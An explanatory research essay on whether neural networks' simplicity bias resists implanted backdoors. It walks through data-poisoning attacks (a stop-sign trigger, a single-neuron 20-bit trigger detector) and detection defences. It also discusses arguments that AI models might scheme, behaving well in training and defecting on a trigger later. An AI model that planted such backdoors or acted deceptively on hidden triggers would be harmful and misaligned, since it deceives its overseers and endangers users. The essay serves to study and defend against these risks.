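# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the ease of implanting backdoors

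## The two findings and the apparent conflict

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when many functions would fit their training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a document. Researchers have good evidence for the bias, including the finding that networks learn the smooth, slowly varying parts of a task before the abrupt parts. They also have good evidence that backdoors are easy to plant. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed only 250 altered pictures in a standard image set of 50,000 to make a network misclassify about nine in ten test pictures that carried the trigger.

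These findings seem to conflict. A network that answers normally except on a rare trigger computes a function with a sudden exception, which a preference for simple functions should discourage. This matters to developers because training that discourages hidden, rarely triggered behaviour would give them some protection without extra effort, even against behaviour their tests never trigger.

### Networks as functions

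A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. In an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the outputs are scores, one for each possible label. In a language model, the inputs are codes for pieces of text, and the outputs are probabilities for the next piece. The network's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes.

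Training sets the network's parameters. The developer supplies examples with the desired answers, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

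Training data never fully determine which function a network learns. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that agree with all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions get the other problems wrong, yet networks trained on the task generalise to problems they have not seen. Something besides the data must determine which of these functions the network learns. This is called inductive bias. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes it as roughly whatever makes a learning process favour one solution over another, apart from the observed data.

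One measure of simplicity is function frequency, meaning how quickly the output changes as the input changes. For example, a network with one output and a single input, x, running from 0 to 1 might compute a slow wave that rises and falls once over that range, or a fast wave that rises and falls fifty times. If both waves range from −1 to 1, moving x by 0.01 changes the slow wave by at most about 0.06 but can take the fast wave from 1 to −1.

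Fourier analysis extends this to functions that look nothing like waves, because a sum of waves,

f(x) = Σ aₖ sin(2πkx + φₖ),

can reproduce almost any function of practical interest. Here k counts the cycles, aₖ is the height of each wave and φₖ its starting point. The terms with small k make up the low-frequency part of the function and the terms with large k the high-frequency part. Spectral bias, also known as the frequency principle, is the tendency of networks under gradient descent to fit the low-frequency part first.

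### Two other uses of "spectral"

Image frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel in a single picture. It is low in a clear sky and high in a herringbone jacket. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, mentions attacks that construct invisible triggers in this frequency domain. Image frequency can be high even when function frequency is low. Suppose a network's output is the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern in the picture. The pattern has high image frequency, but the output grows linearly with the pattern's strength, so the function is about as smooth as a function can be.

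The "spectral signatures" in the title of Tran, Li and Mądry's paper refer to the spectrum of a covariance matrix, a table of how a set of measurements vary together. After training a network on suspect data, Tran and colleagues record the network's internal features for every training image with a given label. They subtract the average, find the direction in which the features vary most, and score each image by its squared distance along that direction. They then delete the highest-scoring images and retrain from scratch. The method works when the poisoned images form a separate cluster in the features. In one test, adding aeroplanes with a trigger to the pictures labelled "bird" raised the largest singular value, which reflects the spread along that main direction, from about 1,194 to 1,613.

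### A poisoned stop sign

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on 10,000 photographs from a public collection. An attacker contributes 100 of them, all photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square pasted on and the label "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, and each altered photograph is a poisoned example. The poison fraction is the share of the training data that is poisoned, here 1%. If the company had gathered a million photographs and the attacker had still contributed 100, the poison fraction would fall to 0.01%, but the absolute number of poisoned examples would stay the same.

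After training, a tester pastes yellow squares onto 200 new photographs of stop signs. If the network labels 190 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate is 95%. The attacker also wants accuracy on ordinary photographs to stay the same, since the company would notice a drop. Li and colleagues define the attacker's goal by these two requirements. Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but their survey also covers attackers who edit a model's parameters directly or add components.

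Training on the mixed collection minimises a weighted sum,

(1 − p) × (average loss on clean examples) + p × (average loss on poisoned examples),

where p is the poison fraction. At 1% the clean photographs outweigh the poisoned ones by 99 to one. But the network can still lower its total loss by getting the poisoned photographs "right", and doing so costs nothing on the clean side as long as the exception stays confined to yellow squares.

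### The protective argument

Spectral bias suggests a reason to expect the attack to fail. In steps:

1. A rare trigger makes the output jump after a small change of input. The yellow square covers a few pixels, and the answer flips from "stop" to "speed limit".
2. A jump is high-frequency. Slow waves cannot turn sharply, so a function that switches on and off within a narrow range of inputs needs fast ones. A bump of width w draws on frequencies up to roughly 1/w.
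3. Networks learn high frequencies late or not at all.
4. So rare triggers should be hard to learn.

The cases below test each of these steps, but some weaknesses are already apparent. In step 1, what counts as "small" depends on how it is measured. Tran and colleagues used triggers as small as one pixel, and they point out that making a network robust to small perturbations would not by itself protect it against such triggers, because letting a single pixel take any value already counts as a very large perturbation under the usual measures. They also found that the trigger's signal was too weak to detect in the raw images but clear in the network's learned features. They attribute this to training, which favours features that amplify the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label.

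How far a network can do this depends on how it trains. In the lazy regime, the internal features barely change, and the network behaves like a fixed-kernel method, whose measure of similarity between inputs is set before training starts. In the feature-learning regime, the features change to fit the data, and two photographs that differ by one pixel can end up far apart in feature space. A function that changes abruptly in pixel space may then change gradually in feature space.

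Step 2 uses function frequency to measure simplicity, and the conclusion changes under other measures. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the program needed to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses for it. The stop-sign backdoor looks simple by program length, because "If there is a yellow square, answer 'speed limit'" is about one line of code, assuming something else already recognises yellow squares.

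Step 3 conflates the claim that networks never learn high frequencies with the claim that they learn them late. The protection would be permanent if networks never learned them, but if they only learn them late, it lasts until the developer has trained for long enough, and developers have their own reasons to train for a long time.

### Soft bias and hard restriction

A hard restriction limits the model class so that it cannot represent some functions at all. For example, a model that can only represent straight lines will never produce a bump, whatever data an attacker trains it on. A soft bias ranks or weights the functions a learner may choose but excludes none.

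Training can apparently override the simplicity bias of neural networks. Belrose and Pope, who think the bias is strong and mostly helpful, describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did about as well as chance on new data. They were also close in parameter space to the good network that ordinary training finds. For one classifier, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on test data, while the bad solutions nearby scored under 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

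So the network could represent the bad functions all along, but SGD didn't find them until someone changed what the loss rewarded. Poisoned examples also change what the loss rewards. In the addition task, the training data don't determine the answers to unseen problems, which leaves room for the simplicity bias to shape them, but in the stop-sign case, 100 photographs specify the output for yellow squares. Good generalisation from clean data is therefore weaker evidence about poisoned data than it might appear.

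Carlsmith gives an example, with numbers he says he made up, in which one kind of outcome starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰ to one over another. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the options, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the advantage, and that is not many in a large training run. He uses the example to warn against inferring too much from the sheer number of ways a model could turn out badly. It is also a reason not to rely on a soft bias for safety, since training may quickly reverse odds that look overwhelming at the outset.

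### Who has relied on the argument

The published argument most clearly related to the protective one comes from a debate about scheming. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is trained by standard methods, has somewhat better than human ability, and understands its own situation. Part of his reasoning is a counting argument that a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme, while the other goals that earn high reward are more specific. He thinks inductive bias, however, mildly favors models that don't scheme. Schemers might have simpler goals, because so many possible goals lead to scheming, but they also have to do extra reasoning about when to behave, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the gain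 in simplicity.

Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument because the same reasoning would predict that networks always memorise their training data and fail on everything else. They also appeal to inductive biases, writing that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas scheming requires a model to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it has left the test environment. This condenses the first three steps above into two sentences, which appear in a list of brief reasons that they planned to expand in a later post. Their final estimate, a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less, rests mainly on their case against the counting argument. They are also discussing scheming that arises spontaneously. They do not claim that an attacker who poisons the data would fail, so applying step 4 to planted triggers goes beyond their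 argument.

The extension is still natural. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats the two problems as related. A deceptively aligned model (close to what Carlsmith calls a schemer) behaves well on ordinary inputs and differently on a "defection trigger", and the training process plays the role of the attacker. ARC proved a result that gives the protective intuition some support. Suppose a backdoored function differs from the original on a share of inputs well below one over the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters. A defender with unlimited computing power can then train several fresh models on samples of the suspect model's behaviour. These come out more "normal" than the backdoored model, so the defender can flag any input where their majority vote disagrees with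 it.

The proof assumes that the trigger is random, and ARC doubts that the method carries over to a model that decides when to misbehave by careful reasoning. Another worry is that many forms of regularisation (pressure towards more normal functions) might favour deception, because strategies built on pursuing a goal are deeper and more general than the alternatives. If so, a simplicity bias could push a model towards the hidden behaviour.

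In the comments on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith welcomed the challenge but objected that they had not surveyed all the main arguments for scheming. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that they counted functions rather than implementations. He argued that a simple function such as a straight line has a huge number of implementations, so a count over implementations, unlike a count over functions, is compatible with networks that generalise. Another commenter said that the simplicity biases of deep learning are poorly understood, and credited much of the field's success to engineers who have learned to guess how a network will generalise and adjust the data accordingly.

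One reply bears more closely on the protective argument. On this view, deception does take more computation than honesty, and most possible networks are bad at it. But anyone worried about a very capable AI already assumes that training has produced a skilled planner, and so has overcome any bias against such abilities. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* restated the general form of the counting argument, including its condition that there be no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Spectral bias, if strong enough, would be such a reason, and experiments can measure its strength.

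## Networks fitted to sine waves

In 2018, two groups independently demonstrated spectral bias by training networks on waves of known frequency and tracking which waves the networks learned first.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to fit the sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The training data were the sum's values at 200 evenly spaced points. The network had six layers of 256 rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Training ran for 80,000 steps, each using all 200 points, so random batch selection could not affect the order of learning.

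In one version of the experiment, all ten waves had the same height. In another, the heights rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of the height, so the fastest wave contributed a hundred times as much to the initial loss as the slowest, but the network still fitted the slow waves first.

The group also tested how robust each learned frequency was by moving all of a trained network's parameters a small distance in a random direction and measuring how much of each wave survived. The high-frequency waves faded much sooner than the low-frequency ones, which suggests that a network can express high frequencies only when its parameters are finely tuned to one another. If a backdoor is a high-frequency exception, disturbing the weights should damage the backdoor before ordinary behaviour.

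### Waves on a curved surface

Real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs, for example, lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel grids, most of which look like static. Rahaman and colleagues imitated this structure by placing 1,000 training points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The target was again a sum of waves, now with 20 to 200 cycles along the curve. As they added petals, the spectral bias weakened and the fast waves became easier to learn.

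This is because frequency along the curve differs from frequency in the plane. If a wave has frequency k in the plane, its frequency along the curve is roughly k times the speed at which the curve moves in the wave's direction. A fairly smooth function of the plane can therefore rise and fall many times along a curve with many petals. This weakens the first step of the protective argument, because a change that looks abrupt along the surface of natural photographs may be gradual in the space where the network operates.

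In a related test, two networks that differed only in their random starting parameters learned to classify points on a 20-petalled flower almost perfectly, but gave very different answers away from the curve. Triggered inputs are often similarly unlike the clean data, since stop signs rarely have yellow squares on them. Clean data therefore do little to determine how a network responds to such inputs.

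### Handwritten digits and photographs

Measuring frequency directly is impractical for images, because the number of possible waves grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Rahaman and colleagues instead used pictures of two digits from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and added a wave to the correct labels. The wave rose and fell with the overall magnitude of the pixel values. When the wave was slow, the network learned it readily and did worse on held-out pictures with their original labels. When the wave was fast, performance on those pictures first improved and later deteriorated, because the network learned the digits before the wave. Making the fast wave taller barely changed the best score reached during training.

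Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, objected that this procedure contaminates the labels and had been tested on only one fairly shallow type of network with a squared-error loss. They left the labels unchanged for training and separately split them into low- and high-frequency parts. The low-frequency part for each image was an average of all the images' labels, with nearby images weighted most, and the high-frequency part was the remainder. They split the network's outputs the same way during training. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error in the low-frequency part fell much faster. This held for several network designs, including VGG16, a deep image classifier then widely used.

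The order in which frequencies are fitted depends on the method. Xu and colleagues compared a neural network with the Jacobi method, which solves equations by repeated correction, on a standard physics problem. The Jacobi method removed the high-frequency errors first, whereas the network started with the low-frequency ones.

They also tested a function that networks learn poorly. The parity function multiplies together a list of inputs that are each +1 or −1, so changing any single input flips the answer. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible lists, and they trained a network on 200 of them. Parity is a fast-changing function, but a sample this small contains slow patterns that are absent from the whole, much as a spinning wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. The network's bias led it to learn those slow patterns, so it generalised badly to the lists it had not seen.

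### Why the slow waves come first

In the lazy regime, where the network's internal features barely move, the order of learning follows from a short calculation. Let y be the list of correct outputs for n training examples, u the list of the network's current outputs, and r = y − u the errors. A step of gradient descent that corrects the error on example j also shifts the output on example i, because the two depend on the same parameters. Let H be the table of these influences: the entry Hᵢⱼ is large when the parameters that matter for example j also matter for example i. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the steps are small, then

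dr/dt = −H r,

where t is training time. In the lazy regime H stays fixed, and this is what it means for the network to behave like a fixed-kernel method.

Some patterns of error have a convenient property: multiplying them by H rescales them and does nothing else. These are the eigenvectors vᵢ, and the scaling factors are the eigenvalues λᵢ, so H vᵢ = λᵢ vᵢ. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns. If cᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the errors, the equation above separates into n independent ones, with the solution

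cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢ t).

Each pattern of error decays at its own rate, and a small eigenvalue means slow learning.

When the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are waves. The influence of one example on another then depends only on the angle between them, so multiplying by H amounts to averaging the errors over neighbouring points. Averaging a wave gives the same wave, but shallower. A high-frequency wave loses more height than a low-frequency one because its peaks and troughs are closer together and cancel more. The eigenvalue is proportional to the fraction of height that remains, so it falls as frequency rises.

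Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for a very wide two-layer ReLU network. For a wave with k cycles around the circle, λ is 1/(π²k²) when k is odd and at least 3, and very close to that for larger even k. Take k = 5 and k = 50:

- For k = 5, λ is about 0.00405. Cutting the error to 5% of its starting value takes ln(20)/λ, or about 740 units of time.
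- For k = 50, λ is about 0.0000406, and the same cut takes about 74,000 units.

A network takes a hundred times as long to learn a sine wave with ten times the frequency. By the time its error on the slower wave has fallen by 95%, its error on the faster one has fallen by only 3%.

They tested this by training networks on single waves until the error fell to 5%. Under a square law, training time grows as k to the power 2. The measured powers were 1.94 for the two-layer network, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. The calculation's assumptions don't cover the last two, which are ordinary deep networks, so their agreement with it is closer than expected. However, the inputs lay on a simple circle, and the researchers left open whether results from the lazy regime apply to large practical systems.

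The delay is longer in higher dimensions. For inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d-dimensional space, the time needed to learn a frequency grows roughly as that frequency to the power d. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, the measured powers ranged from 2.74 to 3.13. With d = 10, doubling the frequency would multiply the time by about a thousand. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, but they are not spread evenly over such a sphere. If they were, high frequencies would take too long to learn in practice. The flower experiments show how much the shape of the data can matter.

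### A delay, with one exception

The factor exp(−λt) goes to zero as t grows for every positive λ, however small. With n training examples there are n patterns of error, so if all n eigenvalues are positive, the network eventually fits any labels, including labels that an attacker chose. The theory therefore predicts that small eigenvalues can delay the fit, possibly for a very long time, but cannot prevent it.

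Basri and colleagues found a case where some eigenvalues are exactly zero, which rules out the corresponding waves entirely. Each unit in a network usually has a "bias term", an adjustable constant unrelated to the biases discussed so far. Earlier theorists had left it out because it seemed not to matter. Basri and colleagues proved that without it, a two-layer ReLU network on the circle cannot represent waves with 3, 5, 7 or any higher odd number of cycles. Such a network can pass through 51 points taken from a three-cycle wave only by combining even frequencies, and it swings wildly between the points. A hard restriction like this can bear little resemblance to a preference for simplicity, since the network can learn a wave with 4 cycles but not one with 3. Restoring the bias terms removes the restriction.

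### Sparse data

The calculation so far assumes that training data are spread evenly, which is the wrong assumption for a rare trigger. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, divided the circle into regions, each with its own constant density of training points. They proved that a wave of frequency κ takes at most on the order of

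κ² / p*

steps to learn, ignoring logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density anywhere on the circle.

Their abstract gives a broader version, in which the time to learn at any point x of a d-dimensional problem is of order κᵈ/p(x), where p(x) is the density at that point. The proof covers only a two-layer network in the lazy regime with data on a circle, and it uses only the lowest density. It also gives only an upper limit on the time, so it doesn't by itself establish that sparse regions are learned more slowly. Experiments support that claim more directly. On a circle with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, the network learned them at speeds in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. On a sphere with one half four times as dense as the other, it learned the denser half about three times as fast. The researchers suspect that their sampling of the sphere made this ratio lower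 than predicted.

If both effects apply, they multiply. An exception that is ten times sharper than the rest of the task, in a region with a hundredth of the data, would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as long to learn. This is the strongest form of the protective argument. The same dependence on data density also matters for how many poisoned documents an attack on a language model needs.

Uneven data density makes it harder for a developer to use the delay by stopping training after the network has learned the ordinary task but before it learns the exception. In one demonstration, the target was a slow wave plus a fast one, with plenty of data on one side and little on the other. The network took 40 epochs (passes through the training data) to fit the slow wave on the sparse side, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave on the dense side. The network learns low frequencies first within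 a region, but not across the whole input space. Stopping early enough to exclude every sharp exception could therefore also prevent the network from learning rare but legitimate cases.

The 2020 paper also extended the theory to deep networks and found that depth weakens the bias at low frequencies. A deep network learns frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, while a shallow one does not. At high frequencies, depth doesn't change how quickly training time grows with frequency. The theorem requires a width that grows as the 24th power of the number of training examples. For ten examples that is already 10²⁴ units, before counting the other factors, so the theorem doesn't apply to any network that has been built. The case for using its predictions in practice rests on experiments. The single poisoned neuron discussed later is simple enough to solve without the lazy assumption.

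### Random labels

Rahaman and colleagues started from a 2017 finding, reported by both Zhang and colleagues and Arpit and colleagues, that deep networks can fit completely random labels with perfect accuracy. Random labels are far from a smooth function of the input, since two nearly identical pictures may carry different labels. No rule connects the pictures to their labels, so the network has to memorise each one. Arpit and colleagues also found that networks learn simple patterns in the data before they memorise.

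Basri and colleagues showed both stages in a single run. They changed half of the MNIST labels at random and trained an image classifier on them. Accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures rose sharply at first, which suggests that the network had learned the real pattern despite the wrong labels. It then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

Poisoned examples should be easier to learn than random labels, because a single rule covers all hundred altered stop signs. A network that can memorise thousands of unrelated errors has ample capacity to learn that rule. The random-label experiments don't show how early in training it would do so, which matters because developers often stop well before a network has memorised everything.

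### Frequency in working image classifiers

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured the frequency of the functions learned by more realistic classifiers. One of their methods extended the noisy-label test to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each image, they moved some of the probability from the correct label to the others, by an amount that followed a wave of chosen frequency. They then checked whether the network's predictions on new images also followed the wave.

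Slow waves appeared in the network's predictions almost immediately, but waves above a certain frequency never appeared in the 250 epochs of training. Since 250 epochs is a realistic length for training such a classifier, this is the best evidence here that a pattern can be learned so slowly that, in practice, the network never learns it. But the test measures only whether the network learned the wave as a rule that extends to new images, so it may still have memorised some of the altered labels. Also, when a wave rises and falls many times between one training image and the next, its values look random, and no learner could recover the rule from them, whereas a learner could recover a shared trigger from the examples.

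The other method avoids retraining. It gradually blends one image into another, records the network's output at 50 to 100 points along the way, and computes the frequencies in those outputs. On CIFAR-10, training raised the frequency between images of different classes and lowered it between images of the same class, and the gap was larger in more accurate models. A good classifier's output should change abruptly between classes but stay smooth within them, so a developer who trains for accuracy is already training for some sudden jumps.

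Wider networks also fitted a wave of given frequency more readily. If that holds generally, the delay shrinks as developers build larger models.

### Activation functions and architecture

The strength of the bias also depends on the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) compares the ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. It analyses a one-dimensional network in which only the output weights change. With ReLUs, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as the fourth power of the number of units. For 100 units, the fastest pattern of error would decay about 100 million times as fast as the slowest. With suitably scaled Hat functions, the ratio stays bounded, so all patterns decay at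 similar rates.

The difference makes sense given the shapes of the units. A ReLU keeps rising indefinitely, so adjusting one changes the output over a wide range of inputs, and many must cancel one another precisely to produce a narrow feature. A Hat unit affects only a short stretch of inputs, so a network of them can build a bump directly.

In an experiment with the target sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), networks using ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, learned the slowest wave first, while Hat networks showed no such order. However, the Hat network's random starting weights were eight times as large as those of the others. Xu and colleagues had derived the preference for low frequencies in tanh networks from small starting weights, so the Hat network's larger ones may explain part of the difference.

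Hong and colleagues also conclude that the bias grows with width. This seems to contradict Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, but the two groups may be measuring different things. In the one-dimensional model, extra units let the network represent finer waves, which are the slowest to learn, so the gap in learning speed between the fastest and slowest waves widens. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues instead asked how readily a network fits one particular frequency.

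By 2025 researchers were treating the bias as something to adjust. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to adjust the shape of the activation function, while an inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with it. They scored each shape by how well those networks generalised. On image classification the search gained little over ReLUs, and when it started from a ReLU it ended close to the GeLU, a smoothed version already in wide use. On regression tasks and tabular data, it found irregular shapes that produced more complex functions and better accuracy. Across 16 tabular datasets, these shapes closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees.

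Teney and colleagues' explanation for tabular data is that a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, often requires an abrupt change in the output. Backdoor triggers also pair a small change in the input with an abrupt change in the output. Developers who work with tabular data have a reason to weaken the simplicity bias, regardless of any security benefit it might have had. Teney and colleagues also cite work showing that untrained networks already prefer simple functions, so part of the bias comes from the architecture rather than from the order in which training fits patterns.

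Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They smoothed the activation function in versions built on ResNet, a convolutional design, and rescaled the layers that normalise the network's internal signals in versions built on the vision transformer. They measured the result by comparing the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in the picture. This comparison concerns image frequency and gives little direct information about function frequency. Smoothing the activations of one ResNet model raised the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely by reducing the response to fine detail. The model hardly changed on a second measure of simplicity, adapted from one used by Teney and colleagues and based on how much the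 output varies between two images.

CLIP models with a stronger bias also performed better on images unlike their training data, but they were less robust to adversarial attacks, in which someone computes a small change to a picture that makes the model misclassify it.

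## A trigger made of twenty bits

The protective argument assumes that a rare exception needs high frequencies. One can check this assumption exactly when inputs are strings of bits. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, each +1 or −1, and a classifier answers +1 or −1. An attacker picks 20 of the bits as a trigger. The backdoored classifier gives the ordinary answer unless all 20 are +1, when it gives the opposite answer. If all strings are equally likely, a trigger of k bits appears in one string out of 2ᵏ, or one in 1,048,576 for k = 20.

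### Frequency on strings of bits

Every function on bit strings can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of bits, much as a function on a line can be written as a sum of waves. Each product is the parity of its bits, the function that Xu and colleagues' network learned poorly. A product of 20 bits changes whenever any one of them flips, so products of many bits correspond to high frequencies. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, defines a function's degree as the number of bits in the largest product in its sum. A constant has degree 0, and a function that copies one bit has degree 1.

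A product's weight is the square of its coefficient. The weights add up to the average of the function's square, by Parseval's identity, which *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) gives for functions of this kind. For a classifier that outputs +1 or −1, the total is 1.

Let t(x) be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let T be the set of trigger bits. Then

t(x) = ∏ᵢ (1 + xᵢ)/2 = 2⁻ᵏ × (the sum of the products of all subsets of T),

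where i runs over T. Each factor is 1 if its bit is +1 and 0 if its bit is −1, so a single wrong bit makes the whole product zero. With two trigger bits, multiplying out gives ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂). With 20, it gives 1,048,576 terms, each with the coefficient 2⁻²⁰.

The exception does contain high frequencies. Its degree is 20, and 96% of its weight lies on products of 6 to 14 bits. But its total weight is very small, because 2ᵏ terms with weight 2⁻²ᵏ each add up to 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for k = 20. If f is the ordinary classifier, the backdoored one is f − 2ft, and the difference between them has a total weight of 4 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000004. Similarly, the narrow bump on a line, with width w and height 1, has a total squared size of only about w.

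### Average sensitivity

A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that would change its output. Averaging over all inputs gives the average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard identity that connects this to frequency:

average sensitivity = Σ (number of bits in the product) × (weight of the product).

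They describe a bias towards low sensitivity as the analogue, for sequences, of the spectral bias that Rahaman and colleagues found.

A classifier that answers +1 when a k-bit trigger is present and −1 otherwise computes a conjunction, or AND. A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all strings contain the trigger, and flipping any of its k bits changes the answer. Another k × 2⁻ᵏ match all but one of the trigger's bits, and on each of these exactly one flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity is therefore k × 2⁻ᵏ + k × 2⁻ᵏ = k × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. For 20 bits that is about 0.00004, whereas the parity of the same 20 bits has an average sensitivity of 20.

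| Bits in the rule (k) | Share of strings that satisfy the conjunction | Average sensitivity of the conjunction | Average sensitivity of the parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.31 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.00004 | 20 |

Adding the trigger to a more complicated classifier has little more effect. Neighbouring strings that both contain the trigger, or both lack it, agree or disagree as before. Only pairs in which exactly one string contains the trigger can change, so the average sensitivity changes by at most 0.00004.

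This is partly a result of rarity itself. Any trigger that appears in a share α of n-bit strings adds at most 2nα to the average sensitivity. For 100-bit strings and α = 2⁻²⁰, the limit is about 0.0002. The conjunction is the least sensitive trigger of its rarity, by a theorem about the boundaries of sets of bit strings that O’Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, credits to Harper in 1964. Rare exceptions are simple by this measure, so a bias toward low average sensitivity alone does almost nothing to stop a learner from acquiring them.

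### What a limit on degree would exclude

A hard restriction on degree would behave differently. Suppose a model can represent only functions of degree d or less. Any two different functions of this kind, with outputs of +1 or −1, disagree on at least a share 2⁻ᵈ of all strings. The proof is short:

1. Subtract one function from the other. The difference is a sum of products of at most d bits, and it is not zero everywhere.
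2. Pick a largest product that appears in this sum, and call its set of bits S. S has at most d bits.
3. Fix all the bits outside S in any way. The product of the bits in S keeps its coefficient, because only a larger product could alter it and there are none.
4. What remains is a function of the bits in S that is not zero everywhere, so at least one of its 2ᵈ or fewer settings gives a disagreement.

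This holds for every way of fixing the other bits, which gives the bound. With d = 10, a backdoored model would have to differ from the correct one on at least one string in 1,024. A tester who tried 10,000 random strings would expect to find about ten errors. The 20-bit trigger would be impossible because it changes only one answer in a million.

But the limit would also rule out useful functions. A model limited to degree 10 could not compute a majority vote over 101 bits, which has degree 101.

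A classifier with the trigger can still meet the softer requirement that most of its weight lie on low degrees. If the ordinary classifier has degree at most 10, the backdoored version has at most 0.000004 of its weight above degree 10. Some defences against backdoors assume that the ordinary function is concentrated on low degrees in this way, but the backdoored function also satisfies that assumption if it allows this much weight on higher degrees.

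### One neuron is enough

A single ReLU can detect the trigger if its input is the sum of the 20 trigger bits minus 19. The sum is 20 when every bit is +1 and at most 18 when any bit is -1, so the unit outputs 1 on the trigger and 0 on every other string. This takes 20 weights equal to 1 and a bias of -19.

The unit does not need finely tuned parameters either. Before the ReLU, its value is 1 on the trigger and −1 or less elsewhere. Each of its 21 parameters could shift up or down by as much as 0.04, and the unit would still respond only to the trigger. So Rahaman and colleagues' finding that high frequencies fade first when the parameters change need not apply to this backdoor.

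Parity needs many more units than the conjunction. The conjunction stays at 0 until all 20 bits are 1, while parity flips each time the sum of the bits increases by one. A layer of ReLUs that works from the sum therefore needs about 20 units to compute parity.

The conjunction and the parity have the same degree, but only the conjunction can be matched in sign by a function of lower degree. The sum of the 20 bits minus 19 has degree 1, and its sign matches the conjunction on every string. No function of degree below 20 has the same sign as the parity on every string. If one did, its product with the parity would be positive on every string, so the average of that product would also be positive. But that average is the function's coefficient on the product of all 20 bits, which is zero for any function of degree below 20.

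*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links higher degree to larger parameters and a more sharply curved loss, partly because the network has to approximate an oscillating function. This explanation fits parity but not a conjunction, which has high degree but doesn't oscillate.

### What poisoning changes

The spectrum above holds if all strings are equally likely. A clean training set of 30,000 random strings would then contain 0.03 triggered examples on average, and usually none. The data would contain no information about the trigger, and a network could ignore it without fitting the data any worse.

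If the attacker poisons 1% of the training set, 300 examples contain the trigger. The trigger's share of the data rises about ten-thousandfold, from 2⁻²⁰ to 1%, and a model that ignores it now gets 1% of the data wrong.

Poisoning also creates low-degree correlations between the trigger bits and the label. Suppose the ordinary labels are unrelated to the trigger bits and every poisoned example has the label +1. For each of the 20 trigger bits, the average product of the bit and the label then rises from 0 to 0.01. The sum of these bits is 20 on poisoned strings. On clean strings it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 4.5. Gradient descent can therefore start with a crude linear rule and refine it.

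If the attacker instead chose random strings whose 20 bits multiply to +1, no set of 19 or fewer bits would be correlated with the label. A learner would have to consider all 20 together to find any correlation.
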